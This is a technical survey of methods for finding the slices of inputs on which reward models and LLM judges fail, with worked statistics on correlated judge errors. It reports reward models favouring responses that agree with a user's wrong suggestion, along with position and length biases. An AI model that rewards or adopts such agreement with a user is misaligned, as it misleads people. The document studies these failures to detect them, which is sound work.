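# Automated slice discovery for locating where reward models and LLM judges fail

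## How reward models and LLM judges fail on part of their inputs

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers usually train it on human comparisons of responses. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade a response or to choose the better of two. Researchers use both to compare systems, and developers use both to train another model, the policy, to produce outputs that score highly. Errors in the scores can therefore affect published comparisons or the policy's behaviour.

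People check how far they can trust a judge by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which usually come from human annotators and can also be wrong. They tend to report one average, which can look good even when the judge is wrong on much of a slice. A slice is a subset of the scored data that shares a property, such as legal questions asked in Polish. Slice discovery methods are algorithms that search for slices with high error without anyone naming the properties in advance.

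Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, found two such slices while checking their own LLM judge. They asked three language models with web search for the BibTeX records (the structured entries from which LaTeX builds a bibliography) of 931 papers, and compared each field with bibliographic databases. Rule-based matching settled 93.6% of the fields. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, labelled each of the rest as partially correct, substituted from another paper, or fabricated. A person then labelled a sample of 521 judged fields by the same procedure and agreed with the judge on 419 of them (80.4%). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67.

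Two fields account for 66 of the 102 disagreements between the judge and the person. They disagreed on 37 of 39 items for the entry type, which records whether a work is a journal article, a conference paper or something else. The judge called every mismatch in this field a fabrication, whereas the person counted related types as partially correct. They also disagreed on 29 of 76 items for the DOI, a paper's permanent identifier. Rao and Callison-Burch trace these disagreements to papers that have one DOI as a preprint and another as a publication, where the judge thought the second DOI belonged to a different paper and the person recognised the same work. On the other seven fields, the judge and the person agreed 91.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.84.

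The judge's errors had little effect on the study's headline result because rule-based matching had already settled most fields. Replacing the judge's labels with the person's changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. The errors had a larger effect on the count of fabrications. The judge labeled 158 fields in the sample as fabrications, and the person agreed on 98.

### How an average hides a slice

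Suppose a judge agrees with the reference labels on 90% of all inputs, evenly spread. Its developers revise the prompt. Agreement now falls from 90% to 60% on a slice that makes up 5% of the inputs, and rises from 90% to 91.6% on the rest. The new total is

$$0.05 \times 60\% + 0.95 \times 91.6\% = 3.0\% + 87.0\% = 90.0\%.$$

Over 10,000 items, errors inside the slice rise from 50 to 200 and errors outside it fall from 950 to 800, so the total stays at 1,000. In general, a drop of $d$ points in accuracy on a share $w$ of the data leaves overall accuracy unchanged if accuracy on the rest improves by $wd/(1-w)$ points. For a slice of 1% and the same 30-point drop, an improvement of about 0.3 points is enough.

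Collecting more human labels on random items helps only slowly. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, describe the usual arrangement, in which people label a small subset of the outputs and the judge labels a far larger set. If the small subset has 200 random items, about 10 of them come from the 5% slice, and at 60% agreement about 4 of those 10 are errors, compared with 1 if the slice were ordinary. Someone reading all 20 errors in the subset is unlikely to notice the difference unless they already suspect what the 4 have in common.

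When researchers recorded a property likely to matter, such as language or task type, agreement between judges and people varied with it. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) used three judges to decide whether a model had complied with a request for misinformation or refused it. The judges matched human annotators in more than 85% of cases for most languages, but agreement was notably lower and more variable for Igbo. In *EVIDENT* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, three judges agreed with people on 88% to 92% of 126 recorded runs, with the lowest agreement on tasks that depend on icons, layout and other visual cues. The disagreements were usually about whether the agent had relied on the right evidence, and rarely about whether it had completed its task. The runs cover three task types in two languages, an average of 21 per combination, so the finer differences could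 easily be due to chance. *JuICE* (2026) cites two benchmarks with larger effects. On JudgeBench, even GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on pairs of responses that call for objective reasoning. On MM-Eval, judges often defaulted to middling scores in languages with little training data.

Reward models show the same unevenness. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four at or near the top of the public RewardBench 2 leaderboard and one older model. One test used only questions on which the reward model ranked the correct answer first when the user suggested nothing. When the user suggested a wrong answer in the prompt, the models favoured the response that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Another test put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, which reduced the models' accuracy at picking them over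 incorrect ones by 22.6% on average.

The older model rewarded verbose answers, as the literature describes, but several of the newer ones penalised verbose correct answers so heavily that they preferred short incorrect ones. Their makers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards verbosity. Someone who checked the newer models against a list of known biases would have looked for a preference for verbose answers, which is the opposite of the actual error. Fein and colleagues could measure these biases because they built test data for each one they had in mind, whereas a search method is meant to find groups of inputs that nobody has thought to test.

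### Why a low reward is not an error

The search needs an error signal for each item, a number that is high where the judge did badly. Because of how developers train reward models, the reward itself can't reliably serve as this signal, so looking for groups of prompts whose responses score low is an unsound way to find a reward model's failures.

The standard training method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, it gives the probability that a person prefers the first as

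$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the reward. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a large gap gives a probability near 1. Developers choose the parameters of $r$ to minimise the negative log-likelihood, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{w}) - r(x_i,y_i^{l})\big),$$

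with $y_i^{w}$ the response that people preferred in pair $i$ and $y_i^{l}$ the one they rejected.

Now take any function $c(x)$ of the prompt alone and define a second reward model by $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. For every pair,

$$r'(x,y^{w}) - r'(x,y^{l}) = r(x,y^{w}) + c(x) - r(x,y^{l}) - c(x) = r(x,y^{w}) - r(x,y^{l}),$$

so each probability, and with it the whole likelihood, stays exactly as it was. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the point as a matter of supervision: the data supervise only differences between rewards. If one prompt's two responses score 4.1 and 3.1 and another's score −2.0 and −3.0, the model predicts the same 73% preference in both cases. Training pairs say nothing about the distance between 4.1 and −2.0. Whatever offset the finished network has was settled by its starting point and by whatever it shares across prompts.

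A low average reward on Polish legal questions therefore has at least two explanations other than a reward model failure. The offset $c(x)$ may happen to be low for such prompts, or the policy may write poor answers to them and the reward model may be scoring those answers correctly. The offset is also harmless when a developer uses the reward only to pick the best of several responses to one prompt, because that choice depends only on differences. It matters when a developer applies a single cut-off to rewards from many prompts, for instance to filter training data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) observes that the theory also allows comparisons between responses to different prompts. Such comparisons would determine the offsets relative to one another, but standard preference data do not contain them.

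### Error signals that a search can use

Wrong ordering is the simplest usable signal. For a pair in which people have picked the better response, it is 1 if the reward model or judge chose the other response and 0 otherwise. It works for both reward models and judges, and the free constant does not affect it. But it gives small and large errors the same weight, and it requires a winner even when the two responses are equally good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the absence of ties among the limitations of the Bradley–Terry model, and a slice full of equally good pairs will show an error rate near one half however good the judge is. A pair can also reveal only mistakes that affect its two responses differently. If a reward model scores bulleted lists too highly and both responses have them, the excess cancels.

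For reward models, the margin loss $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^{w}) - r(x,y^{l}))$ of each pair depends on the size of the gap between the two rewards. It is 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, 0.69 when the two are level and 2.13 when the preferred response trails by 2. A slice can therefore have a high average loss because its margins are small, even if every pair is ordered correctly. For example, a slice in which the reward model orders every pair correctly by a margin of 0.1 has an average loss of 0.64. A slice in which it orders 80% of pairs correctly by a margin of 3 and the rest wrongly by a margin of 1 has an average loss of only 0.30. A search that maximises loss would return the first slice, although it contains no errors. The loss also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward changes the losses but not the orderings, so losses from different reward models can't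 be compared directly.

When a judge grades single responses, the signal is its disagreement with a human grade. For yes-or-no grades, this combines two kinds of error. Shen and colleagues separate them by using a true-positive rate (how often the judge flags a response that people consider a failure) and a false-positive rate (how often it flags one that people consider acceptable). In a slice of 100 responses with 5 failures, a judge that flags nothing disagrees with people on only 5 responses but misses every failure. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) similarly warns that raw agreement in safety grading overstates consistency whenever one verdict dominates. Shen and colleagues add that a single pair of rates for a whole dataset mixes regimes of different difficulty, so they estimate the rates separately within bands of the judge's confidence.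 These bands can show that a judge does worse where it is unsure, but they don't reveal errors it makes with confidence.

When giving numerical grades, LLM judges also tend to use less of the scale than people do. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The judges' scores had 69% to 78% of the spread of a single rater's. A search based on the absolute gap between judge and human scores would therefore tend to return the best and worst answers as a slice, even if the judge had ranked them correctly. Human raters also disagree with each other. On linguistic acceptability, one of the more subjective criteria, two raters' scores correlated at only 0.357, so a good part of the gap between any judge and one rater comes from disagreement between raters.

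Two signals need no human labels. The first is whether a judge's verdict flips when it sees the same two responses in the opposite order. If one response is really better, exactly one of two conflicting verdicts is right, so a flip rate of $f$ on such pairs means an error rate of at least $f/2$, averaged over the two orders. The true error rate can be much higher, since a judge that always picks the longer response never flips but is wrong whenever the shorter one is better. Flips on evenly matched pairs look like errors but do little harm. The test has no direct counterpart for an ordinary reward model, which scores each response separately, but position within the text can still matter. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option around in multiple-choice questions and saw deviations of 2% to 28% between positions.

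The last signal is disagreement with a second judge. It is practical to compute for every item, which makes it attractive for finding small slices. However, it misses cases where both judges make the same error, and recent measurements can be used to estimate how common these are.

### Errors that judges share

If two judges made mistakes independently, a second judge that was usually right would expose most of the first one's errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether judges' errors are independent, using nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges performed natural language inference, which means deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Kohli chose this task because the ChaosNLI dataset has 100 human labels for every item, and used the majority label as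 the reference. He drew 1,000 items from each of three collections, with equal shares of items with high, moderate and low human agreement.

For each judge he recorded a 1 for every item it got wrong and a 0 for every other, and then computed the correlation between each pair of these records. On the main collection the mean correlation $\bar\phi$ was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics turns that into an effective number of independent judges,

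$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2 .$$

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli also simulated nine judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, and their majority vote was right on about 94%.

The most informative items for slice discovery are those that all nine judges got wrong. There were 51 of these among the 1,000 items, and fewer than one would be expected if the judges erred independently. On 319 items all nine gave the same verdict, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. A search for disagreement between judges would treat these roughly 29 errors as the most reliable items in the data. On the 51 items that all nine got wrong, 51% of the verdicts were "contradiction", which is the correct label for only 16.5% of the collection.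 Slice discovery is meant to find this kind of pattern, which comparing the judges with one another would miss.

Items that arguably have no correct answer, because people disagree about them, explain little of the overlap in the judges' errors. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the effective number of judges rose only to 2.7. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with fixed correct answers, it was 2.0, although the panel's accuracy there was 92.7%. All nine judges also favored the response in first position on that test, even though the prompt told them not to. Rewording the prompt or raising the sampling temperature had almost no effect, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the correlation stronger. Adding a second judge from another company also offers little protection, since the three most strongly correlated pairs in the panel were all made up of judges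 from different companies.

The judges in Kohli's study date from 2024 and 2025, but newer judges share more of their errors with each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the same quantity for groups of judges on 400 pairs from RewardBench v2.

| Judges | Number | Mean accuracy | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
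| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The six Gemini, GPT, Claude and Grok models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Those six plus the five open-weight models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three judges in the third row make the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. If two judges have the same error rate $p$ and error correlation $\rho$, the second is wrong on a fraction $p + \rho(1-p)$ of the first one's mistakes, which is about 60% for $p = 0.08$ and $\rho = 0.56$. A pair has only two possible verdicts, so two judges that are both wrong also agree. Comparing verdicts with a second judge of this class would therefore reveal about 40% of the first one's mistakes.

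It is unclear how much of this correlation comes from shared blind spots, and Hossain and colleagues say their experiment does not identify the cause. If 4% of the reference labels were wrong, three judges with 92% measured accuracy and otherwise independent errors would show a correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of labels at random and saw hardly any change, but they used the weaker open-weight judges, which make so many errors of their own that a few bad labels matter little.

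A weaker judge from a different tier shares fewer errors with a strong one (the mean error correlation between the two groups was 0.07), so its disagreements can help reveal the strong judge's errors. But the open-weight judges are wrong on about a third of the pairs, so most of these disagreements are their own mistakes, and a search based on them may only find where the weak judge fails.

LLM judges can also agree with one another while differing systematically from people. In Mukherjee and colleagues' study, judges' scores for linguistic acceptability correlated with one another at 0.356, almost exactly the level among human raters, but with the human scores at only 0.207. The gap was much narrower for task quality, a criterion with checkable requirements, where judges' agreement with people was 88% of the agreement among people. Disagreement between judges is therefore least informative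 on subjective criteria, where reference labels are also hardest to get. It can suggest where to look for failures, but its absence does not show that a slice is free of them.

### The slice discovery problem

The problem and its standard formulation come from work on classifiers. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a face recognition system that may do badly on elderly women and a driving system that may do badly on steep roads. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving text, in which a detector misses toxic comments aimed at a particular demographic group.

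Yu and colleagues start from a fixed model $f$, a loss $\ell$ and a validation set of inputs $x$ with labels $y$. The data must be separate from the training set, because a deep network fits its training data so well that few informative mistakes remain there. The task is to learn one or more slicing functions $g$ that assign 1 to the items in a slice and 0 to all others, such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y) \mid g(x,y)=1\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] + \epsilon ,$$

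and such that the slice is as coherent as possible. Here $\epsilon$ is the smallest excess error that the investigator cares about. For a judge or reward model, one of the error signals above takes the place of the loss. The input becomes a prompt together with one response or two. A slice can then be a property of the prompt (its language), of a response (a hedged answer) or of the relation between responses (the better one is the shorter). Since $g$ may also look at the label, a slice can turn out to be one that nobody can recognise on new, unlabelled items.

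The inequality alone is too easy to satisfy. A "slice" made up of every item the judge got wrong has an error rate of 100%, but it doesn't help predict which new items the judge will get wrong. Requiring coherence, the degree to which the items share one property or fail for one reason, rules out such a slice, but the formal statement doesn't define the term. Yu and colleagues complain that there was no accepted way to measure coherence without labelling the true slices beforehand.

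The citation judge shows that a slice can meet the requirement of a high disagreement rate without meeting the requirement of a single cause. The judge disagreed with the person on 19.6% of fields overall. For entry types the rate was 94.9%, and the items failed for one reason, a missing rule about related types. For DOIs the rate was 38.2%, which is also above any moderate $\epsilon$, and the reported reason is that the judge treated preprint and published versions as different papers. The full cross-tabulation of labels in Rao and Callison-Burch only partly supports this. The judge's label "substituted" coincides with the person's "partially correct" in only 16 fields across the whole sample, so that explanation can cover at most 16 of the 29 DOI disagreements, unless one of the published figures is wrong. Adding a rule about preprints would then fix at most about half of the DOI disagreements.

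## Clustering embeddings to find high-error groups

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for an input, and inputs with similar content usually get similar embeddings. Polish legal questions, for example, should lie close together, so if a judge often fails on them, a search for regions with many errors can find them even if nobody recorded their language or topic. Researchers developed such searches for classifiers, mostly of images, and pairwise judges differ from classifiers in ways that affect how the searches work.

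### Domino

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is a method that embeds the items, clusters them, and describes each cluster in words. For photographs, it uses embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give an image and its description similar embeddings. For chest X-rays and EEG recordings, the researchers trained similar networks on that data and the doctors' reports.

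The clustering step has to look for errors as well as similar content. One simple way is to append each item's loss to its embedding and cluster as usual. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often fails, probably because one extra number has little effect among hundreds. They built the errors into a Gaussian mixture model instead, which treats the data as draws from several bell-shaped clouds. In Domino's version, each cluster $j$ generates the embedding $z$ from a Gaussian distribution, the correct label $y$ from a table of probabilities $p_j$, and the classifier's prediction $\hat y$ from a second table $\hat p_j$. Within a cluster the three draws are independent. The fit maximises

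$$\sum_i \log \sum_j \pi_j \, \mathcal{N}(z_i \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j)\; p_j(y_i)^{\gamma}\; \hat p_j(\hat y_i)^{\gamma},$$

where $\pi_j$ is the cluster's share of the data, and $\mu_j$ and $\Sigma_j$ are the centre and spread of its cloud.

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the label and prediction count relative to the embedding. At $\gamma = 0$ the model clusters by embedding alone. Eyuboglu and colleagues used $\gamma = 10$. Suppose the label "fracture" has probability 0.5 in one cluster and 0.1 in another. For an X-ray with that label, the label term favours the first cluster by a factor of 5 at $\gamma = 1$ and by a factor of $5^{10}$, about 9.8 million, at $\gamma = 10$. The X-ray then joins the second cluster only if its embedding fits there far better. High values produce clusters with a single type of error, such as missed fractures, but can also group unrelated items. Eyuboglu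 and colleagues advise users to lower $\gamma$ when the clusters look incoherent and to raise it when they contain too few errors.

Domino alternates between estimating which cluster each item belongs to and re-estimating the clusters. At the start, nearly all items in a cluster share one combination of label and prediction, because starting from the embeddings alone gave clusters that mixed errors with correct predictions. Domino fits 25 clusters and returns those with the largest value of $\sum_c |\hat p_j(c) - p_j(c)|$, which compares how often each class $c$ is predicted in cluster $j$ with how often it is the correct label.

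To describe a cluster, Domino averages the cluster's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class, which removes what the items share with the rest of their class. Domino then searches a prepared list for the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result, so it can't describe a property that is missing from the list. For the ImageNet photographs, the list combined "a photo of" with each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia.

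### How often Domino found a known slice

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a trained classifier and a known slice on which the classifier's accuracy was more than 10 points lower than elsewhere. They created the slices by changing the training data. For a rare slice, they reduced a subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class. For a correlation slice, they made the label correlate with another attribute, so that the classifier learned to rely on that attribute and failed on examples where the correlation did not hold. For a noisy label slice, they mislabeled up to 30% of a subclass. Of the settings, 984 use photographs, 221 use chest X-rays, 30 use EEG recordings, and none use text.

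The main measure is precision-at-10, the share of a discovered slice's ten most strongly assigned items that belong to the known slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that Domino identified 36% of the known slices, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. On photographs, Domino ranked the slice's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice.

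It is hard to tell from these figures how much of a slice Domino recovers, since ten correct items are enough for a perfect score even if the slice has hundreds. The benchmark also scores only the best match among the returned slices, whereas someone with an unknown failure has to work out which slice to look at. On correlation slices, which make up 706 of the 1,235 settings, splitting the data by label and prediction sometimes worked better than the mixture model. Domino's advantage was clearest on rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, where its mean precision was 0.64, about twice that of the next-best method. A later human study, discussed below, tested whether people could recognise what the items in a Domino slice have in common.

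### Spotlight

Domino built on an earlier method, Spotlight, which looks for one bad region at a time and ignores the structure of the rest of the data. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, place a movable region in the representation that the classifier itself computes in its last hidden layer. Every item gets a weight

$$k_i = \max\big(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\; 0\big),$$

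where $x_i$ is the item's representation, $\mu$ the region's centre and $\tau$ a number that controls its width. The weight is 1 at the centre, 0.75 halfway to the edge, and 0 from a distance of $1/\sqrt{\tau}$ onwards. Spotlight moves and resizes the region to maximise the weighted average loss

$$\sum_i \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}\,\ell_i \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i k_i \ge S .$$

The minimum size $S$ prevents the region from shrinking to the single item with the highest loss. d'Eon and colleagues found that regions covering about 0.1% of the data were too small to show a common theme, while regions covering about 10% were too broad to concentrate on errors. They settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data. The search starts with a region that covers the whole dataset and gradually shrinks it, with a penalty that keeps the total weight above $S$.

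To find another region, Spotlight multiplies each item's loss by $1 - k_i/\max_j k_j$ and repeats the search. This reduces the loss to zero at the centre of the first region and leaves it unchanged outside that region. The procedure has no stopping rule, so users continue until the new regions have low loss or no recognisable theme.

d'Eon and colleagues tested Spotlight on a sentiment classifier and 20,000 Amazon reviews. Reading the reviews in each region it found revealed little, so they compared word frequencies with those in the whole sample. The first region contained many Spanish reviews, which the classifier consistently classified as negative because it had been trained only on English sentences. The second contained long reviews of novels, and the third contained reviews that mentioned returns or customer service. Almost all the individual reviews with the highest loss were mislabelled,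 such as a complaint about a "waste of money" with a rating of four or five stars. Spotlight requires errors to lie close together, which helped separate systematic failures from scattered labelling mistakes.

A second text test, on a question-answering model, produced less useful results. The regions concentrated on questions about packet switching and civil disobedience, the two topics with the highest loss, but had little other structure. The model computes one representation for each token (a word or part of a word), and d'Eon and colleagues had used only the first token's. They concluded that a richer representation was probably needed.

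D'Eon and colleagues also tested Spotlight on planted errors. They took 3,000 images in ten broad classes, each made up of six subclasses of 50 images, and randomised the labels of one subclass without retraining the classifier. Across 600 runs, Spotlight's F1 score, which combines the share of selected items that belong to the subclass with the share of the subclass selected, was typically around 0.7. Clusters from an ordinary mixture model did as well in some runs and much worse in many others. Because the errors came from changed labels, the test shows that Spotlight can't distinguish a group of wrong predictions from a group of wrong reference labels. Random labels from ten classes also make the classifier appear wrong on about 90% of the subclass, a far higher error rate than is likely in most slices of a judge's data.

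Spotlight does not always find the group with the highest loss. In the preprint of the same work, *The Spotlight* (d'Eon and colleagues, 2021), two of the 20 clusters from an ordinary mixture model had a higher average loss on the Amazon reviews than Spotlight's first region, though both contained fewer reviews.

### Grouping errors by their causes in the training data

Items with similar content can fail for different reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore call a slice coherent if the model is "wrong for the same reason" on its items, and look for the reason in the training data. Their method, InfEmbed, uses influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test item $z$ would change if the model were retrained without a training item $z'$:

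$$I(z',z) = \nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

Here $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Two test items have a common cause in this sense if the same training items affect both in the same way.

A full list of influences has one entry for each training item, which makes it too long to cluster directly. Wang and colleagues approximate $H^{-1}$ and compute a short vector for each item, usually 100 numbers, such that the dot product of two vectors approximates the influence of one item on the other. They then apply K-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of $K$ centres. A variant keeps splitting clusters until it finds ones that meet the user's criteria, such as at least 25 items and at most 40% accuracy.

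For a classifier's last layer, and ignoring the rescaling by $H$, Wang and colleagues show that the similarity of two items is

$$(y-p)^{\top}(y'-p') \times x^{\top}x',$$

where $y - p$ is the difference between the correct label and the predicted probabilities, and $x$ is the last-layer representation. Items end up together when the classifier represents them similarly and makes similar mistakes on them, so there is no weight like Domino's $\gamma$ to tune. Once there is a cluster, the same vectors identify its "opponents", the training items that most increase the loss on it. In one ImageNet slice, a classifier confused vine snakes and analogue clocks with other things. All of the strongest opponents shown for that slice contained a clock hand, which looks somewhat like a snake. A person still has to notice what the opponents have in common.

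The formula also makes it easy to misread a cluster's accuracy. When the classifier is right and confident, $y-p$ is close to zero, so the method tends to separate errors from correct predictions with similar content. Wang and colleagues applied it to a news classifier that was right on 93% of 7,600 articles and wrong on 475. Nine clusters of at least ten articles had accuracy of 10% or less. Together they held 452 articles at about 3% accuracy, so they contained roughly 438 errors, or 92% of the total. One cluster consisted of 45 business stories that the classifier labelled as world news, perhaps because they name countries. Its accuracy was 0%, but this does not mean that the classifier fails on every business story that names a country. Measuring the error rate on such stories requires including the ones it got right.

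Another cluster held 139 articles about technology companies. For most of them, the dataset's label is science and technology and the classifier's is business. Wang and colleagues suggest that the dataset's labels may be wrong. A similar cluster in a judge's errors would be a reason to check the human verdicts before changing the judge.

### Measuring coherence by nearest neighbours

Yu and colleagues measure coherence without labelled slices or training data. They link each item to its $k$ nearest neighbours in an embedding space and define the manifold compactness of a slice $\hat S$ as

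$$MC(\hat S) = \frac{1}{|\hat S|}\sum_{i,j \in \hat S} q_{ij},$$

where $q_{ij}$ is 1 if item $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ and 0 otherwise. This is the average number of an item's nearest neighbours that are also in the slice. A large slice can include more neighbours than a small one, so Yu and colleagues compare slices of equal size.

Variance, the more familiar measure of how spread out embeddings are, should fall as a group becomes more specific. In a dataset of celebrity photographs it sometimes rose, for example from 36.2 for blond people to 39.6 for blond men. Compactness, however, increased every time Yu and colleagues narrowed a group, both in that dataset and in a set of chest X-rays.

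Their search gives every item a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and maximises

$$\sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n .$$

The first term rewards high loss and the second rewards compactness. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and $\alpha$ is the largest share of the $n$ items that the slice may include. Unlike Domino, the method needs only a loss for each item, so it isn't limited to classifiers.

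They searched for a high-error slice among online comments labelled as toxic, 61% of which a classifier recognised. Accuracy was 25% in the slice their method found, compared with 49% in Spotlight's and 56% in Domino's. To describe the slice, they gave ChatGPT ten comments from it and ten from the whole toxic category, asked for the main difference, and checked the answer themselves. They concluded that the classifier tends to miss toxicity in comments that strongly support minority groups, but ten comments are a small basis for that description.

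Wang et al. and Yu et al. both compared their methods with Domino on Domino's benchmark. The table gives precision-at-10 on photographs. PlaneSpot, another clustering method, reduces the last-layer representation to two dimensions and adds the classifier's confidence.

| Method | Tested by | Rare | Correlation | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | Wang and colleagues | 40% | 45% | 60% |
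| Influence embeddings | Wang and colleagues | 65% | 55% | 67% |
| Spotlight | Yu and colleagues | 28.7% | 32.3% | 43.2% |
| Domino | Yu and colleagues | 52.5% | 36.2% | 51.7% |
| PlaneSpot | Yu and colleagues | 18.1% | 26.1% | 29.4% |
| Manifold compactness | Yu and colleagues | 61.1% | 47.4% | 60.6% |

Each newer method scored higher than Domino when the same team ran both. However, Domino's scores differ by about 8 to 13 points between the two papers, so the table can't show which of the newer methods is better. The original Domino paper reported a precision of 0.64 on rare and noisy label slices, which is higher than either team measured for Domino and about the same as the newer methods' scores on those slices.

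The ranking also depends on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues ran a second one, SpotCheck, in which a classifier with several planted failures looks for squares in artificial images. Influence embeddings found 91% of the failures, PlaneSpot 85%, Spotlight 79% and Domino 64%. PlaneSpot, which came last on the other benchmark, was close to the top on this one. Influence embeddings also had the highest rate of false discoveries, at 15% compared with 7% to 9% for the other three methods. d'Eon and colleagues had already questioned Spotlight's low scores in the original Domino paper, which they suspected came from learning rates that were too low. The Domino paper also used 1,000 optimisation steps per region, compared with 5,000 in their own experiments.

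The most recent of these methods, *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), changes how error groups are described. Konforti and colleagues argue that a description written by a separate language model has no connection to how the classifier reached its prediction, and may be wrong about the cause. They use concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts such as "dark skin" and then compute the class from those concepts alone. Their method clusters errors by the predicted concepts and explains each cluster by the concepts that most affect membership in it. They report that it recovers known failures better than earlier methods. Ordinary LLM judges have no such bottleneck. A judge whose scores on listed criteria are combined by a fixed formula is similar, but when a judge scores the criteria and then writes its own verdict, the verdict may not follow from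 the scores.

### What to embed when the model is a judge

A limited search found no published application of these methods to a reward model or an LLM judge. The nearest work is by Zhang and colleagues, who study toxicity classifiers. An algorithm selects a few items, a person labels whether each belongs to a slice, and the algorithm uses those labels to look for the rest of the slice. Any estimate of how well the methods above work on judges is therefore an extrapolation from classifiers.

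A classifier has one input to embed, but a pairwise judge has a prompt and two responses, and the choice of what to embed determines which slices the search can find.

| What is embedded | Slices it can reveal | Slices it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Topics, languages, types of task | Any property of the responses |
| One response | Format, tone, length, and often topic | Contrasts between the two responses |
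| The difference between the responses | Contrasts, such as a confident answer against a hedged one | Topics, and properties that both responses share |
| The prompt and the difference, side by side | Contrasts that mislead the judge only on some prompts | Slices too small to survive the finer division |

Suppose 10% of prompts are medical, and in half of all pairs one response is confident and the other hedged. The judge is wrong on 40% of the medical pairs with this contrast and on 5% of all other pairs. Clustering by prompt would show a medical slice with an error rate of 22.5%, because half of its pairs lack the contrast. Clustering by the difference between responses would show a confident-against-hedged slice with an error rate of 8.5%, because most of its pairs aren't medical. Only clustering by both would isolate the pairs with the 40% error rate, which make up 5% of the data.

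The embeddings can come from the judge itself, as in Spotlight, or from a separate network, as in Domino. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared the two on photographs and found that, with trained classifiers, embeddings from separate networks gave a precision-at-10 nearly 15 points higher than the classifier's own representation. The gap was much smaller on correlation slices, where the classifier relies on a misleading attribute and so has to represent it. Conversely, d'Eon and colleagues warn that if a classifier identifies birds by their background, its representation may contain little about the birds, in which case Spotlight could not separate them by type.

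For judges, this suggests searching the judge's own representation for properties that it wrongly rewards, such as bulleted lists, and a separate embedding for properties that it overlooks, such as subtle factual errors. However, separate text embeddings may reflect topic much more than tone or format. Sparse autoencoders, which a later section covers, can pick such features out of a model's representation one by one. Because LLM judges compute a separate representation for each token, they also raise the difficulty that d'Eon and colleagues met with question answering. Judges that are available only through a company's interface usually don't expose their representations.

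Clusters of text responses should be easier to describe than clusters of images, because any text embedding puts responses and candidate phrases in the same space. But a phrase such as "ignores the requested length" may not lie near the responses it describes, because those responses are about other subjects.

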